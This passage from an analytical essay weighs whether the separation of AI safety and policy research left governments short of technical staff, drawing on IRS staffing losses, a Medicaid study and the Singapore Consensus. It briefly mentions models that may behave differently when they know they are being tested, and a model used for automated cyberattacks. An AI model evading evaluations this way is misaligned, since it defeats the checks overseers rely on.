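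An agency that hires slowly can lose most of its candidates. Suppose that 15% of those remaining accept another offer each month. The agency would still have 72% of its original candidates after two months but only 23% after nine, and the missing ones would probably include those whom other employers wanted most.

Arun Gupta gave similar evidence of interest. He runs the NobleReach Foundation, a non-profit that places technologists in public service. His first programme drew 250 applicants for 20 places, and the next two drew 1,300 and 3,000. Gupta and Anastasoff both run organisations that bring people into government, so they have a reason to say that better recruitment can solve the problem. An applicant may also know nothing about testing frontier models. Still, low pay and slow security checks are unrelated to how AI safety researchers divided their work.

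### The office that closed in 1995

From the early 1970s, the US Congress got technical advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote reports on subjects from energy to computing. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, nineteen years before MIRI published its agenda. People who want more expertise in Washington often cite the closure, with some reason, since such an office could have told legislators in 2023 that nobody had a method for detecting large training runs.

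Keeping the office open would not have supplied the people who were hardest to find, though. It studied technology and advised Congress but had no laboratory, so it would not have given the Commerce Department anyone who could test a model. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, never closed, yet in June 2023 the British department responsible for AI still had one frontier AI researcher. The American closure may explain some of the weakness of Congress, but it explains very little of the shortage of testers in either country.

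### A shortage with no link to AI safety

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has described a similar shortage in an area unrelated to AI safety research. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from ten reported in August 2022, and most aimed to improve its efficiency or catch tax fraud and non-compliance. In 2025, a single research and analytics group lost 63 employees who had worked full-time or part-time on AI. The agency planned to use more AI but had not identified which skills it needed or made a plan to fill the gaps.

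These losses followed a political decision. The Trump administration pushed out nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees across the federal government in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). The IRS lost about 40% of its IT staff and about 80% of its executives.

The agency whose engineers misjudged the Boeing 737's flight software is another example. It had regulated aircraft for decades but still lacked people who fully understood one new system. Ordinary causes such as budget cuts, poor planning and pressure from industry are therefore enough to leave an agency short of expertise. That doesn't prove that the same causes operated in London in 2023, where the missing specialists were much rarer than tax analysts or IT staff.

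How much the government spends on testing is a political choice, and the IRS figures also suggest that Washington had money for AI. The research group that lost the 63 employees estimated that it spent over $28 million on AI in fiscal year 2025, nearly three times the annual budget of the American center that tests frontier models.

### How many people could a united field have supplied?

In 2022, an estimated 8 to 15 of the about 400 people in the whole field did technical governance work as their main job with large-scale risks in mind. If closer contact between the two tracks had raised this to 40, or 10% of the field, there would have been 25 to 32 more such specialists worldwide. If a quarter of them had gone into government, which is a generous assumption given where AI graduates go, governments would have gained roughly six to eight.

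This would have been a big change for one ministry. In 2022 Britain's department could have had several people who knew how to test a model, and they could have started on definitions and human baselines a year earlier. If the same people had been divided among London, Brussels and Washington, each capital would have had two or three advisers and no laboratory.

The supply of people probably mattered more once several governments wanted them at the same time. If each of the ten members of the international network of institutes had wanted 30 technical researchers, as many as Britain had in May 2024, they would have needed 300 in total, about the number Hilton estimated were doing technical safety research worldwide. Governments can also recruit from outside the safety field, as Britain did, but ten countries might not all have been able to hire as quickly.

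The separation may also have helped. The British taskforce hired people who had spent years on technical safety problems. If they had spent half that time on policy papers, they might have understood government better but AI models less well. Nobody knows which mix of experience would have served the taskforce best.

### The case that it was costly

For almost a year after the EU's duty to evaluate the riskiest models began to apply, developers and officials had no agreed standard for meeting it, so developers had to guess what officials would accept. Critch argues that a missing technique gives companies an excuse, but the argument would be much stronger with a documented case of a company that escaped a duty this way.

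Few people knew both fields, and some evidence from outside AI suggests that this kind of shortage can do harm. During the pandemic, US states kept people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, without the usual eligibility checks. When the checks resumed, the federal health agency and the US Digital Service, a team of government technologists, helped four states with them. A November 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, which Anastasoff cited at the Washington conference, compared these states with the others. It estimated that the help increased automated renewals by 21.6 percentage points and reduced procedural denials, in which people lose their insurance over paperwork, by 8.3 points.

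The Medicaid study compares places that got technical help with places that did not, which is rare in this debate. But the technologists were repairing a process whose goal everyone understood. An official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release has a vaguer goal and can't easily see afterwards whether the decision was right.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation, spoke at the same event about oversight. She said technologists can help lawmakers move from general questions about values to detailed ones about how a system works and what choices its designers made. Her organisation puts technologists on its policy teams and keeps them in touch with technical colleagues elsewhere. If more AI safety organisations had done this from 2016, more people would have learned both technical and policy work.

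The case is strongest for verification. If the tools that company employees requested in July 2026 take five years to build, a programme started when Brundage and Avin recommended chip security in 2020 might have finished in 2025. How much was lost by not starting one depends on how likely governments were to use the tools. To take an invented figure, if there was a 2% chance that the United States and China would have agreed on limits in 2026 with good verification, and no chance without it, then the delay removed that 2% chance. People who think an unrestrained race could be catastrophic will consider this a large loss, while people who expect AI to develop safely will not. No one has a good way to estimate the real figure.

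### The case that it was not

Before 2023, few governments wanted what an integrated field would have offered. Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021 that governments monitor AI, but no government set up a body to test frontier models until 2023. By then, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made AI a subject that voters and ministers talked about.

Europe is a partial exception, because the EU was already writing its AI Act in 2021. The Future of Life Institute, an organisation close to AI safety research, warned legislators early about the gap in the Commission's proposal, but the warning took almost two years to have much effect. More advisers might have shortened the delay, though the timing suggests that ChatGPT did more to end it.

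Early rules might also have fixed wrong ideas in law. A legislator who asked the leading safety researchers in 2017 what to regulate would probably have heard more about cleaning robots than about language models. American agencies still use a definition of AI that Congress wrote into a defence act for the 2019 fiscal year, but the guidance based on it has changed. In 2023, agencies had to include every regression model (a statistical method of fitting a line to data, far older than computers) in their lists of AI uses. In 2024 they no longer had to. IRS officials told GAO that the definition of AI was "a moving target".

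This is a good argument against detailed early laws but a weaker one against early expertise, since officials who understand the technology can correct a flawed rule, as the Commission did with its draft compute threshold. An office with a few technical staff in 2018 could have followed the field without writing rules and been ready to advise in 2023.

The American experience since 2025 counts against the view that a lack of knowledge was the main obstacle. The Associated Press reported that the center that tests frontier models lost its permanent leadership and stopped publishing its research, although OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Technical AI governance was growing at the same time, so its methods were improving while the government used them less.

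Closer ties between researchers and officials in the 2010s might have won the center supporters in both parties who would have protected it, but that would have taken political organising, which technical papers on evaluation would not have provided.

### Remedies that companies did not use

In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published an update to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. According to its summary, "Many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods", which bears directly on the cost of late methods. The summary adds that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and more accountability for developers.

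The clearest example is sexual abuse material. The Consensus describes the science of preventing it as comparatively mature, and identifies the main obstacles as agreeing on standards, getting companies to adopt them, and building safeguards that users can't remove. Incidents of "nudification", the use of AI to make a real person appear naked, have greatly increased, partly because some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards. A new research programme would have done little to make a company turn on filters that already existed.

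Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the benefits of some safety measures are spread over everyone, while the costs fall on the company that slows down or pays for them. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm, of which the company would have suffered only $5 million. Society would gain $90 million, but the company would lose $5 million. It probably won't adopt the safeguard unless a law, a court or its customers change its incentives. Those incentives would be the same even if technical and policy researchers knew each other well.

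Mengesha applies the argument to a narrower problem than the Consensus does, the lack of plans for what to do when prevention fails. He also cites experiments in which players decide how much to pay to avoid a shared disaster. When they don't know how much is needed, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate and understand the stakes. This restores some of the importance of technical work, because better tests could reduce disagreement about where the danger begins, which might make it easier for companies to agree on a limit.

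The remark in the Consensus should not carry too much weight. It gives no count of the incidents, and "many" could mean a large majority or a substantial minority. It also says that the incidents were preventable, not that anyone foresaw them. Some harms were foreseen in print. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors warned about automated hacking in 2018, and the Consensus notes that attackers used an Anthropic model for largely automated cyberattacks in 2025. But it doesn't say that existing methods would have stopped those attacks.

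The same document expresses much less confidence about severe risks. It describes AI evaluation as an immature field and calls for harder cyber tests, tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments. A lack of methods therefore seems to be a poor explanation for many of the incidents so far, but a better explanation for the weak defences against more severe ones.

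Accountability also requires officials who can test whether a company's filter works, so unused remedies are a reason for more technical staff in government, even if nobody invents anything new. And if companies had usable methods that nobody made them adopt, the neglected work may have been on the policy side, among the lawyers and regulators who could have changed the incentives. The Consensus treats AI policy research as out of scope, but it sorts its research priorities by policy area, and its contributors include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and of the EU's AI Office.

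### Cause and sequence

Much of the evidence that the separation caused the shortage is that one event followed another. The early agendas mostly left policy to others, governments later wrote rules that assumed tools that didn't exist, and in 2026 company employees asked for tools that nobody had finished. Weak political interest before 2023 could have led to all of this without the separation, because it gave researchers little reason to study regulation and officials little reason to hire researchers. The staffing shortage doesn't even fit the sequence, since governments were attracting very few AI graduates before the agendas existed.

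The most useful evidence about cause comes from comparing Britain in June 2023 with Britain in May 2024. Researchers were presumably about as divided at the end of that period as at the start, but government funding and interest had risen sharply, and the government had built a technical staff almost from nothing. In the United States, the government's technical capacity fell along with political support, even though the field of technical governance grew. Both cases suggest that a lack of political will limited staffing more than a lack of qualified people did. Neither is a clean experiment, though. Britain could recruit from Google DeepMind in London, and a country without such a company might have offered the same money and found nobody to hire.

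The cases of the IRS and the aviation regulator show that a shortage of expertise can arise without the separation, and the Medicaid study shows that technical help can change what a government achieves. This is evidence about causes in general, but it is not directly about AI safety.

The best available way to judge whether the separation delayed governance tools is to compare two of them. Safety and governance research were equally separate when researchers worked out how to count training compute and when they neglected verification. Compute counting was ready years before any law needed it, but verification is still years away. Most of that difference must come from something else, such as the difficulty of the engineering or the lack of a buyer for secure chips. The separation may also have slowed verification, but the only evidence so far is that the separation came first.
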